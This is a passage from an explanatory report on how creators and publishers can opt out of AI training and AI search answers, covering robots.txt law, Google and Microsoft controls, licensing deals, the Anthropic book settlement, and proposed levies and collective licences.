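The national news group would probably find its forty titles on the large developer's list. It could compare the collection period with the date of its first robots.txt rule to see whether the developer had collected its pages after the group refused. If so, the group would have a strong reason to ask questions, though a list of domains does not identify the pages or show which crawler collected them.

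Most illustrators learn little from the summary, even when it lists a site that hosts their work. A social network with millions of users would almost certainly appear, but a user could not tell from that whether the developer had taken her pictures. The public datasets named in the summary may be more useful. If Common Crawl is among them, anyone can look up a web address in its public index, although this takes some technical confidence and shows only that the archive holds the page.

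The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders who ask about their works on particular domains. It has promised to review the template based on experience. A duty to answer such questions would help small sites more than a longer list would, because their owners could ask about a domain whether or not it ranked high enough to be listed.

### Whether ignoring robots.txt is unlawful

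US law has given little support to owners when developers ignore their robots.txt rules. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken a law against bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The judge reasoned that robots.txt no more controls access to a website than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. The robots.txt specification also says that its rules do not authorise access. The decision concerned only that claim, and owners can still sue over the copying itself, but the outcome would then depend on whether training is fair use, not on the robots.txt file.

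A developer that bypassed active blocking would be easier to challenge under the same law, because a block controls access. In the United States, a site that only asks crawlers to stay away has a weaker legal position than one that refuses to send them pages.

The consequence of ignoring a valid reservation is clearer in the EU, where the text-and-data-mining exception no longer applies and the developer needs another exception or the owner's permission. But no court in the European cases described in the previous section held a company liable because its AI training crawler had ignored a robots.txt rule that covered it. The Dutch publishers came closest to testing this, but their robots.txt files did not name the crawler they were suing over. Legal scholars have argued that violating robots.txt can have legal as well as ethical consequences, but courts have not yet settled the extent of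 the legal ones.

The companies that have gone to court over scraping are large. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. Reddit could make that claim because it had the logs and people to analyse them. A lawsuit can also force a developer to disclose internal records of its training data that outsiders could not otherwise see. A person who can't afford a lawyer never reaches that stage unless she can join a class action.

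European regulators offer a cheaper route than a lawsuit. The Commission's AI Office supervises the duty to respect reservations, whether or not a company has signed the code of practice, and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Creators would not receive the money, but the threat of a fine might protect people who could never sue.

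Companies that signed the code must also provide a contact point and accept complaints from rights holders. Complaining is free, but a complaint must be precise and supported by evidence. The two journalists could attach a page from their server log. The illustrator would first have to persuade her host to search its log, and she could not complain about a copy that a crawler found on the café's website unless the café persuaded its own host to do the same.

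## What opting out costs, and who is paid to opt back in

Site owners who know how to opt out may still decide against it because opting out can lose them readers, depending on what they refuse. Keeping pages out of AI training does not change a site's ranking in Google or Bing, according to Rijo's account of the new shared signal. But until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results, only by giving up search traffic.

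### Controls for training, AI answers and search

Google builds AI Overviews from pages that its search crawler, Googlebot, has already collected. An owner who wanted to stay out of them had two options. Blocking Googlebot took the pages out of search or left them listed without a description. A "nosnippet" tag kept them in search but removed the text beneath each link. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent, according to Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*. (Liu was not part of the team that surveyed artists.)

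On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to separate the two. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it covers the two invented journalists as well as a national news group. Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from live use in AI answers. It may not lower their search ranking for doing so, or get round a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere. Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages follows in March 2027. The order applies only to what Google shows people in the UK.

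Google extended its response to websites worldwide on 31 August 2026. The response is a new setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) and the AI features in Discover, its news feed. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that the setting will not act as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. The setting does not affect training. To opt out of that, Google directs owners to Google-Extended, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

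| Control | AI training | AI answers | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Refuses Gemini training | Removes pages from Gemini's answers, but not from AI Overviews | No effect |
| Google's Search Console setting | No effect | Removes the site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | No effect, according to Google |
| Microsoft's NoArchive tag, until 1 March 2027 | Refuses | Removes the page from answers by Copilot, Microsoft's assistant | No effect |
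| Shared training line at Microsoft, from 1 February 2027 | Refuses | No effect | No effect |
| Microsoft's AI Grounding preference, from 1 February 2027 | No effect | Refuses or limits live use, page by page | No effect |

Microsoft's change could cause problems for owners who convert a site gradually. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores all the old NoArchive and NoCache tags there. Pages not yet converted then default to allowing live use. A photographer who started with her home page would unintentionally open the rest of her portfolio to live use. Sites that still use the old tags on 15 December 2026 can set a temporary preference during the transition. Owners will also be able to choose a middle setting, which lets Copilot use a page but keeps it out of a service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

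The European Commission has not yet ordered anything comparable. In December 2025 it began investigating whether Google had used publishers' content in AI Overviews without letting them refuse. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that regulators sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the new setting, and that the answers could decide the outcome. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the five groups submitted further evidence after AI Overviews launched in France in July. A fine could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue. The EU decision described in Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) is separate and does not cover AI Overviews.

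Turkey's competition authority acted sooner. Its interim order of 8 October requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews while staying in search, and to offer them value-based terms without discrimination (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). In the United States, a federal court dismissed lawsuits over the issue by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, and both have appealed.

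### Why few sites leave AI Overviews

Almost no publishers left AI Overviews once Google let them, though they had long complained that they could not. Meng Liu compared about 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers with 180,000 that block none, using archived Google results for 129,000 searches. Only a site's owner can see its opt-out setting in Search Console, so Liu looked for sites that kept their search position but disappeared from the sources in AI Overviews. For example, AI Overviews cited Zyppy, a search consultancy that announced its opt-out, on six of the ten results pages where it ranked shortly before the setting opened, and on none of the seven where it ranked while opted out.

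A week after the setting opened to everyone, Google was still citing more than 99.5 percent of the sites that block AI crawlers. By mid-November, the share of sites with no citations had not risen among either large or small sites. But eleven weeks is a short time, and an owner who withdrew only one section of a site would be hard to detect. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended got that rule from Cloudflare's managed file, so many of their owners may never have thought about AI Overviews.

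Opting out of AI Overviews does little for a single site because the overview still appears and cites other sites. Two randomised experiments that Liu cites found that AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appear. An article on ProMarket reports that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 percent of clicks in its own experiment. A site that would get 100 clicks from a set of searches without AI Overviews might get 60 with them, including about five from its citations. If it opted out, it would lose those five without recovering the other 40.

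Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* suggests that subscription-based and niche titles might try opting out, while publishers that depend on advertising can't risk losing Google traffic. The two journalists get most of their readers through Google, so they couldn't risk it either if they depend on advertising.

Owners also lack the figures they need to decide. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters Digital, told Digiday, "There's not enough data." Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports on how often a site's pages appear in AI features, but publishers want to know how many readers click. The CMA's order requires Google to supply detailed figures on how users engage with their content.

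### Traffic after a site blocks AI crawlers

Blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt may also reduce traffic, at least for the largest publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, studied 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point. It compared each site's traffic after it blocked with that of sites that had not yet blocked or never did. The comparison ends in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so that the feature would not distort the result.

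Weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks after a site blocked AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman found similar falls in three traffic datasets, including one that records the browsing of a household panel, so the loss is probably not just from fewer bot visits. But the household estimate was imprecise and could be consistent with no loss. When Zhao and Berman followed sites for longer, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reported a 23 percent loss, an outdated figure from an earlier version of the paper.

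They also looked at the 500 largest news sites by size. This table converts their estimates into percentages:

| Rank by traffic | Estimated change in weekly visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| 51–100 | −3.4% | −13.2% to +7.5% |
| 101–500 | +1.7% | −9.3% to +13.9% |

The largest sites seem to lose the most, but the ranges overlap too much to establish a difference between the groups. Traffic estimates are also less accurate for smaller sites. A local news site would probably rank well below 500th, so its owners can't learn from the study whether they would lose readers by blocking.

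It is also unclear how a block would reduce visits so quickly. Blocking a training crawler cannot change a model that already exists, and chatbots sent publishers few readers before May 2024. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them directly. This explanation is more plausible for crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, and the study counted a rule against any AI crawler as a block. In a 2026 paper that Meng Liu cites, Yu-Kai Lin found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. On this evidence, the safer choice for a small site is to block training crawlers and allow search crawlers.

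### Blocking as a bargaining position

A publisher can charge for its pages only if it can withhold them. Liu argues that Google had little reason to pay publishers to stay in AI Overviews as long as leaving meant losing search traffic. The CMA expects its order to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. A publisher could benefit without opting out, if its threat to do so is credible.

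A publisher's threat to block an AI company carries more weight when the company can't easily replace its content. Suppose ten local news sites report on the same council meetings, any one of them is enough to answer users' questions, and an AI company would lose €100,000 a year if it had none. If one site blocks the company, the company can use the other nine, so the block gives that site no bargaining power. If all ten block it together, they could ask for up to €100,000 a year, or €10,000 each. A national news group with exclusive reporting can bargain alone because the company can't get that reporting elsewhere.

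Large owners have removed blocks after making deals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues tracked dropped their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers with OpenAI agreements, such as Dotdash Meredith, whose sites include Investopedia and Allrecipes. Some of the agreements require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages when it uses them. The 484 sites have far fewer owners, since several of these publishers run dozens of sites.

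A publisher that stops blocking an AI crawler has not necessarily been paid to do so. The British publisher Future removed the GPTBot rules from the robots.txt files of more than ten sites in May 2024 and left the rest of the files unchanged. Its chief executive said in August that it had no partnership with OpenAI, but the two companies announced one in December. Future may have opened its sites while it was negotiating, or it may have wanted its articles to appear in ChatGPT.

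### Which rights holders get licences

AI companies mostly buy from organisations that can license many works in one contract. The table lists examples from each main type of seller. Reddit, Wiley and Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, disclosed their own figures. The *Wall Street Journal* reported News Corp's, and Bloomberg reported Shutterstock's.

| Seller | Sum | Creators' share | Whether creators could choose |
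|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, including credits | None announced | No choice announced |
| *Le Monde*, to OpenAI and others | Not disclosed | 25% to journalists | The paper decides |
| Shutterstock, picture library | $104 million in 2023 | Payments from a contributor fund; percentage not published | They can opt out of future datasets |
| Taylor & Francis, academic publisher | More than $75 million in 2024 | Royalties under existing contracts | The publisher did not ask them first |
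| Wiley, academic publisher | $40 million in the year to April 2025 | Royalties under existing contracts | No opt-out |
| HarperCollins, book publisher | $5,000 per title for three years | Half, or $2,500 | Authors had to agree |
| Universal and Warner, record companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Artists choose whether to take part in the new AI services |
| Reddit, discussion platform | $203 million in contracts of two to three years | Nothing | No |

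Whether creators have a choice depends largely on their contracts. Many academic authors sign their copyright over to the publisher, and staff journalists usually don't own their articles. HarperCollins asked its authors for permission, and Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in. Cambridge publishes academic books, so other academic publishers could also have given their authors a choice.

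*Le Monde*'s journalists get a share partly because the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires publishers to give journalists an appropriate part of their revenue from the press publishers' right. Like Company relied on the same right against Google. The rule does not cover an AI company's payments for books or pictures.

More recent deals have also gone to well-known companies. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta signed agreements in December 2025 with publishers such as CNN, Fox News and *USA Today*. Meng Liu also cites trade press reports that Google has invited roughly a hundred publishers into a scheme that pays them when its AI answers draw on their work. There is no public list of these publishers, and a small publisher has no obvious way to get an invitation.

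Low prices per work help explain why individuals rarely get contracts. The picture library Freepik told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for two to four cents each. At four cents, the invented illustrator's 600 drawings would bring in $24, less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. The invented novelist would earn more from an offer like HarperCollins's, but that offer covered only selected non-fiction titles.

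### Collecting societies

Collecting societies could solve the problem of small sums by selling one licence on behalf of thousands of creators. In April 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a licence for training generative AI, meant for writers and publishers too small to negotiate their own deals. It was developing the licence with ALCS, which represents writers, and a similar body for publishers. Neither the agency nor ALCS appears to have published figures for the licence's revenue or for payments to members.

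Sweden's music society, Stim, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025. AI companies pay licence fees and a share of their revenue, and Stim relies on software that traces which songs influenced an AI model's output. Its first customer was Songfox, a small Stockholm company. Stim does not appear to have published how much its songwriters have received, and the licence can bring in only modest sums if the largest developers don't buy it.

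Some Nordic licences may also charge for uses that are already free. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether the region's collecting societies comply with the EU directive that governs them. Viveca Still, a senior adviser at Finland's finance ministry, considers it clear that AI companies need permission to include protected works in their output, but not for uses that a copyright exception clearly covers. A society that sells a licence for those exempt uses may be breaching its duties towards customers.

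Opting out is important for creators who want payment, because EU law already lets companies mine unreserved online works for free. A collecting society therefore has little to sell unless someone has reserved the rights. Research organisations don't need permission to mine works for science, so they have no reason to pay even when the rights are reserved.

Even a large licence might pay each member little. Suppose a society with 100,000 members earned as much as News Corp does from its deal with OpenAI, about $50 million a year. If it kept 10 percent for its costs and shared the rest equally, each member would get $450 a year. With a more realistic $1 million, each would get $9. In practice, societies usually pay according to how much people use each work, so well-known writers and songwriters would get more and most members less.

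Publishers are still divided on whether to bargain together. The newsletter News Machines says some are trying to be as visible as possible to AI crawlers while others are building collective licensing, and that neither approach is proven.

### Pay-per-crawl and marketplaces

Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A site owner can allow each crawler, block it or charge it a fixed price per page. When a crawler requests a priced page, Cloudflare's network returns the price with the web's "payment required" code, 402. If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Charging a crawler whose operator has no payment arrangement has the same effect as blocking it.

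Anyone who manages a domain could in principle earn money this way without a lawyer or a meeting with an AI company, but the sums would be small. If the two journalists have 5,000 articles and charge one cent per page, a company that fetches everything once would pay $50, and ten such companies would pay $500. The journalists would earn more from crawlers that return often for fresh news, but a company can decline to pay and get its local news from another site. Cloudflare does not appear to have published how much site owners have earned.

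TollBit, the company that reported on crawlers ignoring robots.txt, runs a similar service. In February 2026 Microsoft launched a marketplace where publishers set terms and AI companies pay according to use. Microsoft says the marketplace is for publishers of every size, but those it named at launch included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Hearst. Created by Humans, a start-up that works with the US Authors Guild, lets book authors license their own titles. None of the three companies seems to have published a total for payments to small creators.

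Perplexity has been more open about its formula. In August 2025 it set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80 percent of the revenue from a new subscription. It is unclear from these figures how much a small site would get.

The illustrator could not use pay-per-crawl for pictures on a host's website, because the host controls the domain and would set the price and receive the money. She would have a better chance with a marketplace that sells works instead of access to sites, if AI companies buy there.

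### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest known payment to authors over AI came from a lawsuit over piracy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. He let the authors sue as a class, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book before legal fees.

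No author had to opt out to qualify, and opting out did not help anyone who failed the other conditions. A book had to meet all of these:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror.
- It had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN.
- Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

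About 482,000 books met the requirements, or roughly one for every 15 copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of the copies were duplicates, so the ratio does not measure the share of authors who were excluded. But the registration rule clearly excluded many authors whose books were in the libraries.

Suppose the novelist's second book came out in Britain in 2018 and Anthropic downloaded it from Library Genesis in June 2021. The book qualifies for the settlement if his publisher registered it in the United States in 2019, but not if the publisher registered it in 2022, after the download, or if nobody registered it, even though Anthropic copied the same text in each case. By default, the settlement splits the money for a qualifying trade book equally between author and publisher, so he would get about $1,500 before fees.

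The rule reflects US law on damages. A copyright owner who registered in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proving any financial loss. An owner who registered too late must prove the actual loss, which for one pirated novel might be the price of a copy. Foreign authors can sue in the United States without registering, but they must register in time to claim statutory damages. Anthropic therefore faced potentially enormous damages for books registered in time and small damages for the rest.

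Registration favours authors whose publishers handle it routinely. Self-published authors have to know to register, and a publisher with no American sales has little reason to pay for it. In 2025, the US Copyright Office let photographers register up to 750 pictures in one application for $55. An application for a single drawing cost $45, so registering the illustrator's 600 drawings one at a time would have cost her $27,000.

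## Proposals for creators who do not opt out

Most creators in the surveys and website counts had never opted out, so EU law lets developers mine their online work for free. Critics want to change this default, either by requiring developers to ask permission first or by making AI companies pay.

### The argument against opt-out rules

The critics' case has four premises.

1. The law allows a use unless the rights holder refuses it.
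2. Refusing takes knowledge and control.
3. Large rights holders have much more of both than ordinary creators do.
4. People who could not have refused have not agreed by staying silent.

If all four are true, an opt-out rule takes work mainly from ordinary creators who never agreed, while large companies can refuse or sell.

Defenders can accept the first premise and deny that the law needs anyone's consent. Copyright has long let people quote from books without asking, and without treating a novelist's silence as agreement. On this view, the EU allows mining because the public benefits, and the right to refuse is an extra concession. Biga, in a policy brief for the Lisbon Council funded by Meta, adds that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, also argues for keeping the rules for training and outputs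 separate in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026).

Rules on AI outputs help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats. They do little for the hypothetical illustrator if clients stop hiring her because an image generator can imitate her style, since copyright does not usually protect style. If a generator did copy her work, she would have to notice the copying and pay to sue over it.

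The shared robots.txt signal and platform defaults make refusing easier, which is the best reply to the second premise. But the signal helps only people who control a website, and a default helps only if the platform sets it to refuse.

Organisations also narrow the gap in the third premise by opting out on their members' behalf, as Sacem did. This helps a songwriter in a collecting society, but not an illustrator who belongs to none.

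Defenders can answer the fourth premise by saying that many silent creators don't mind their work being used for training, as some artists' answers in the 2024 survey suggest. If so, silence is poor evidence of either consent or objection, and lawmakers have to ask which default would go against fewer creators' wishes.

### Which default makes fewer mistakes

Suppose 800 of 1,000 creators object to training and 200 are willing, and one in ten creators in each group acts on their preference. Under an opt-out rule, 80 objectors opt out and developers use the work of the other 720. Under a permission rule, 20 willing creators say yes and developers lose the work of the other 180. If only 200 creators objected, developers would use the work of 180 objectors under an opt-out rule and lose the work of 720 willing creators under a permission rule.

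If people are equally slow to act under an opt-out rule and a permission rule, the default that most of them want is wrong for fewer of them. Nearly all the German photographers refused to supply pictures for training, which favours asking them first. Nobody has surveyed site owners in general, and many shops want chatbots to know their products. The evidence for a permission rule is much stronger for professional creative work than for the whole web, although a crawler may have difficulty distinguishing such work from other content.

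The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A developer that leaves out one willing illustrator loses 600 drawings out of billions of pictures, while an unwilling illustrator whose drawings are used cannot withdraw them from the trained model. But the developer's losses add up if nearly everyone is left out by default.

Biga estimates that the EU would gain €942 billion more in GDP by 2035 under an opt-out rule than under a permission rule, and that unrestricted mining would add another €258 billion. The first figure depends on his assumption that a permission rule would substantially slow AI development, but Europeans could probably still buy models trained elsewhere. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its own evidence on copyright's effect on AI development as "limited and uncertain", which is a reason to treat such precise totals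 cautiously.

### Five alternatives for a creator who does nothing

| Rule | If the illustrator does nothing | What she must do to be paid | How she can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU opt-out | Developers may train for free | Reserve her rights and find a buyer | Make a valid reservation |
| Permission first | Developers may not train | Agree to a licence | Do nothing |
| Consent at the point of use | Users may not generate pictures by reference to her | Register her conditions | Do nothing, but this does not stop training |
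| Levy on AI services | Companies pay into a fund | Apply to the fund | The levy gives her no way to refuse |
| Compulsory licence | Developers may train and must pay | Claim her share | Usually impossible, unless she restricts access to the work |
| Collective reservation | A society refuses or negotiates for her | Claim her share from the society | Tell the society |

None of the proposals requires creators to edit a website's files. They differ in what creators must do instead, and in whether they protect creators' work or only their income.

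### Asking permission first

A permission rule would remove four of the six hurdles. The illustrator would not have to know about crawlers, control a file or word a reservation, and the rule would cover the copy of her work on the café's website. It would still depend on developers obeying it, and she would still need a way to find out if they did not.

Britain shows how much a permission requirement depends on developers complying with it. British law has no exception for commercial text and data mining, so a developer that copies works there for commercial training generally needs permission. But in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency dropped its claim over training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The UK government expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules.

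Permission is also expensive to obtain. If a developer needed works from a million rights holders and spent €5 on each request, it would spend €5 million before buying any licences. Google could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Biga describes the risk as a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can veto a use that nobody can go ahead with it.

Developers could avoid most of this cost by buying from large catalogues. The illustrator's drawings would then stay out of training, but she would have little chance of being paid, since a €5 request costs more than buying a hundred pictures at the prices Freepik reported.

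### Consent at the point of use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent when someone uses a model. Their example is a user who asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes.

One program would identify the song and the singer in the request, and another would look up both in a registry where every work and artist is opted out by default. The song has no entry, so the system would refuse. Grimes has an entry, modelled on her real partnership with two music companies, but it allows her voice only with a user's own material, so the system would also refuse for that reason. If the user uploaded an original song, the system would generate the track, record the use and make Grimes eligible for payment.

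A creator could change or withdraw her conditions at any time, which is impossible once a model has trained on her work. She would not need a website, and copies of her work elsewhere would not matter because the check applies to the name in the request. But companies would have to run the check, and people who run openly released models on their own computers could skip it.

The main weakness is that few users would type the invented illustrator's name. They would ask for "a watercolour fox for a children's book", and Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can give consent for a whole genre. They also warn that well-known artists may gain most. If a model had learned from the illustrator's drawings without learning her name, the check would give her neither payment nor protection. The system fits Sony's music business much better because its performers are famous.

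### A levy on AI services

In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, the Amsterdam law professor Martin Senftleben proposes that companies pay for supplying generative AI. Collecting societies would have to manage the money, which could finance social and cultural funds to improve authors' living and working conditions.

He ties the payment to AI output because a charge on training would make Europe a less attractive place to develop AI. A developer could avoid a training charge by moving its computers abroad, but moving them would not avoid an output charge if the law applied to everyone selling AI services in the EU. According to a review on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, the money would compensate authors for income they lose to AI-generated work.

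The levy would work even if no creator had heard of it, and regardless of which copy a developer had used. Checking a company's sales is also easier than checking what its crawlers collected. But the levy would not let anyone refuse training. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, presents the aim as removing copyright obstacles to training while ensuring that authors are paid. A photographer who objects to training itself would be paid for a use she opposes.

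heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives* reports that the legal scholar Josef Drexl would add a citizens' levy for journalism. Voters would decide each year which publishers received the money, and publishers would have to spend a minimum share of their costs on paying journalists. The two invented journalists could easily meet the pay condition, but they would have to compete for votes with a national news group.

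### A compulsory licence with payment

In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed without asking, but they would have to pay royalties, which a central body would collect. Creators could not refuse. *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (Geiger, 2025) argues for a legal right to payment in Europe.

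The most detailed European levy proposal is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by Paul Keller. Companies that provide access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of the resulting revenue into one fund, wherever they had trained the models. Developers could then train on publicly available content even if its owner had opted out. Authors could not sign away their right to payment, even if a publisher demanded it. Keller consulted the AI developers Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which had already called for a European content levy, but Open Future takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

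The illustrator would no longer need a valid reservation or a cooperative host. She could still refuse, but only by putting her drawings behind a paywall or another access control, where clients could not browse them. The journalists would face a similar problem because most of their readers arrive through Google. A publisher with loyal subscribers could keep its articles out and sell licences separately, so the plan would still give large rights holders more choices.

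### Collective reservation by default

Lawmakers could instead create a legal presumption that a collecting society manages the rights of everyone in its field. The society could then refuse AI training on behalf of all of them or negotiate a licence. Unlike Sacem's declaration, the presumption could cover people who never joined the society.

This would solve the bargaining problem of the ten local news sites, since an AI company could not play them off against each other. NOPA (2026), the association of Norwegian composers and lyricists, told the European Commission that collective bargaining may be the only option where nobody can track the use of works. Such deals would pay NOPA's members. Developers would still have to know which works a society covers, which is fairly easy for articles on news sites but hard for an unsigned drawing on a café's website.

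A default licence is an opt-out scheme, because creators who dislike the terms have to opt out. In late 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed letting collecting societies license non-members' works for AI training, but it withdrew the plan in early 2025 after creators protested. A default refusal would avoid that objection, but it would pay no one until the society agreed a deal.

### How the money could miss ordinary creators

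A levy, like a collecting society's licence, could pay each person little. Suppose AI companies earned €10 billion a year from European customers and paid a levy of 2 percent, or €200 million. The cultural sector employs about 8 million people, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), so if the money were shared equally, each would get €25 a year. Grants could make a real difference to fewer people, but someone would have to choose the recipients.

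If a society shared €10 million among 10,000 members according to past earnings, and 100 of them had earned half of all royalties, those 100 would get €50,000 each and the rest about €505 each. High-earning members may also have more say over the rules, because EU law lets countries allow societies to limit members' voting rights based on how much money they receive.

Publishers can also claim part of the money. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort, the society for writers, had wrongly paid publishers a fixed share of money owed to authors. German law has since normally guaranteed authors at least two-thirds. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi (2025) argue that authors and performers often do not get a fair share of copyright income in general. Open Future would therefore reserve a share for them, but it does not specify how much.

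Keller's plan would give libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters a significant fixed share of the money. Creative Commons supports a levy that would pay for a general open information fund and give individual creators no right to payment.

Finally, a society can pay only people it can identify, so an illustrator without reliable records could miss a payment she is entitled to. Senftleben writes in *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing* that documenting many separate works can be too expensive for small suppliers of photographs and illustrations, because each picture earns so little. He cites a 2020 study estimating that data problems made at least 15 percent of Slovak, Estonian, Hungarian and Dutch works difficult to exploit.

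### What governments have done

The UK considered an opt-out rule and dropped it. Its consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, offered four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, a broad data mining exception, and an exception with an opt-out. The government preferred the opt-out, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Creators feared that it would devalue their work and that opting out would be impractical. Some AI companies and researchers also objected, saying that the rule would be stricter than those of competing countries.

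Many respondents used template letters from campaign groups, so the total partly measures how well those groups organised. On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that sources close to the technology secretary had signalled the change in May 2025.

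Ministers chose no replacement and will not intervene in the licensing market for now, although some respondents worried that large organisations would take most of the benefit. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the subjects of further work include creator control and independent creatives.

*Generative AI and Copyright*, a 2025 study by Nicola Lucchi commissioned by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, found that the EU's text and data mining exceptions fit AI training badly. It called for uniform opt-outs, transparency and fair licensing. On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on the subject by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

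In its resolution, the European Parliament calls current opt-outs "often impractical" but does not ask for a general permission rule. It wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage a list of exclusions. It also wants each sector to have voluntary collective licences that individual creators can join. For press content, it suggests collective management by default, which publishers and journalists could leave. It opposes letting AI companies buy a global licence for a flat fee, and so opposes the simplest kind of compulsory licence.

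Its proposal on evidence could help individuals most. If a developer did not fully disclose its training material, courts would presume that it had used a protected work unless it proved otherwise, so the illustrator would not have to show how her drawing reached the training data. If she won, the developer would pay her reasonable legal costs, though she would still have to bring the case.

In reply, the European Commission promised to examine the mining exceptions and explore new licensing measures, but it did not commit to replacing the opt-out. A call for evidence that closed on 25 June drew 432 responses, according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that a further consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November and covered AI, live-event piracy,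 payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026) says a legislative proposal could follow in 2027. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of 44 German creators' organisations, expects one in the first quarter of that year.

EU governments have pressed the Commission for new copyright rules. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) put the number of countries at 11 on 17 November, and *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026) put it at 15 three days later. Germany then proposed its own European payment model, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reported on 27 November.

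Under the German plan described in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026), rights holders who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Companies would owe money when AI output directly competes with human work. The plan does not yet specify how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition, so the illustrator cannot tell whether she would be paid if a generated fox replaced one of her commissions.
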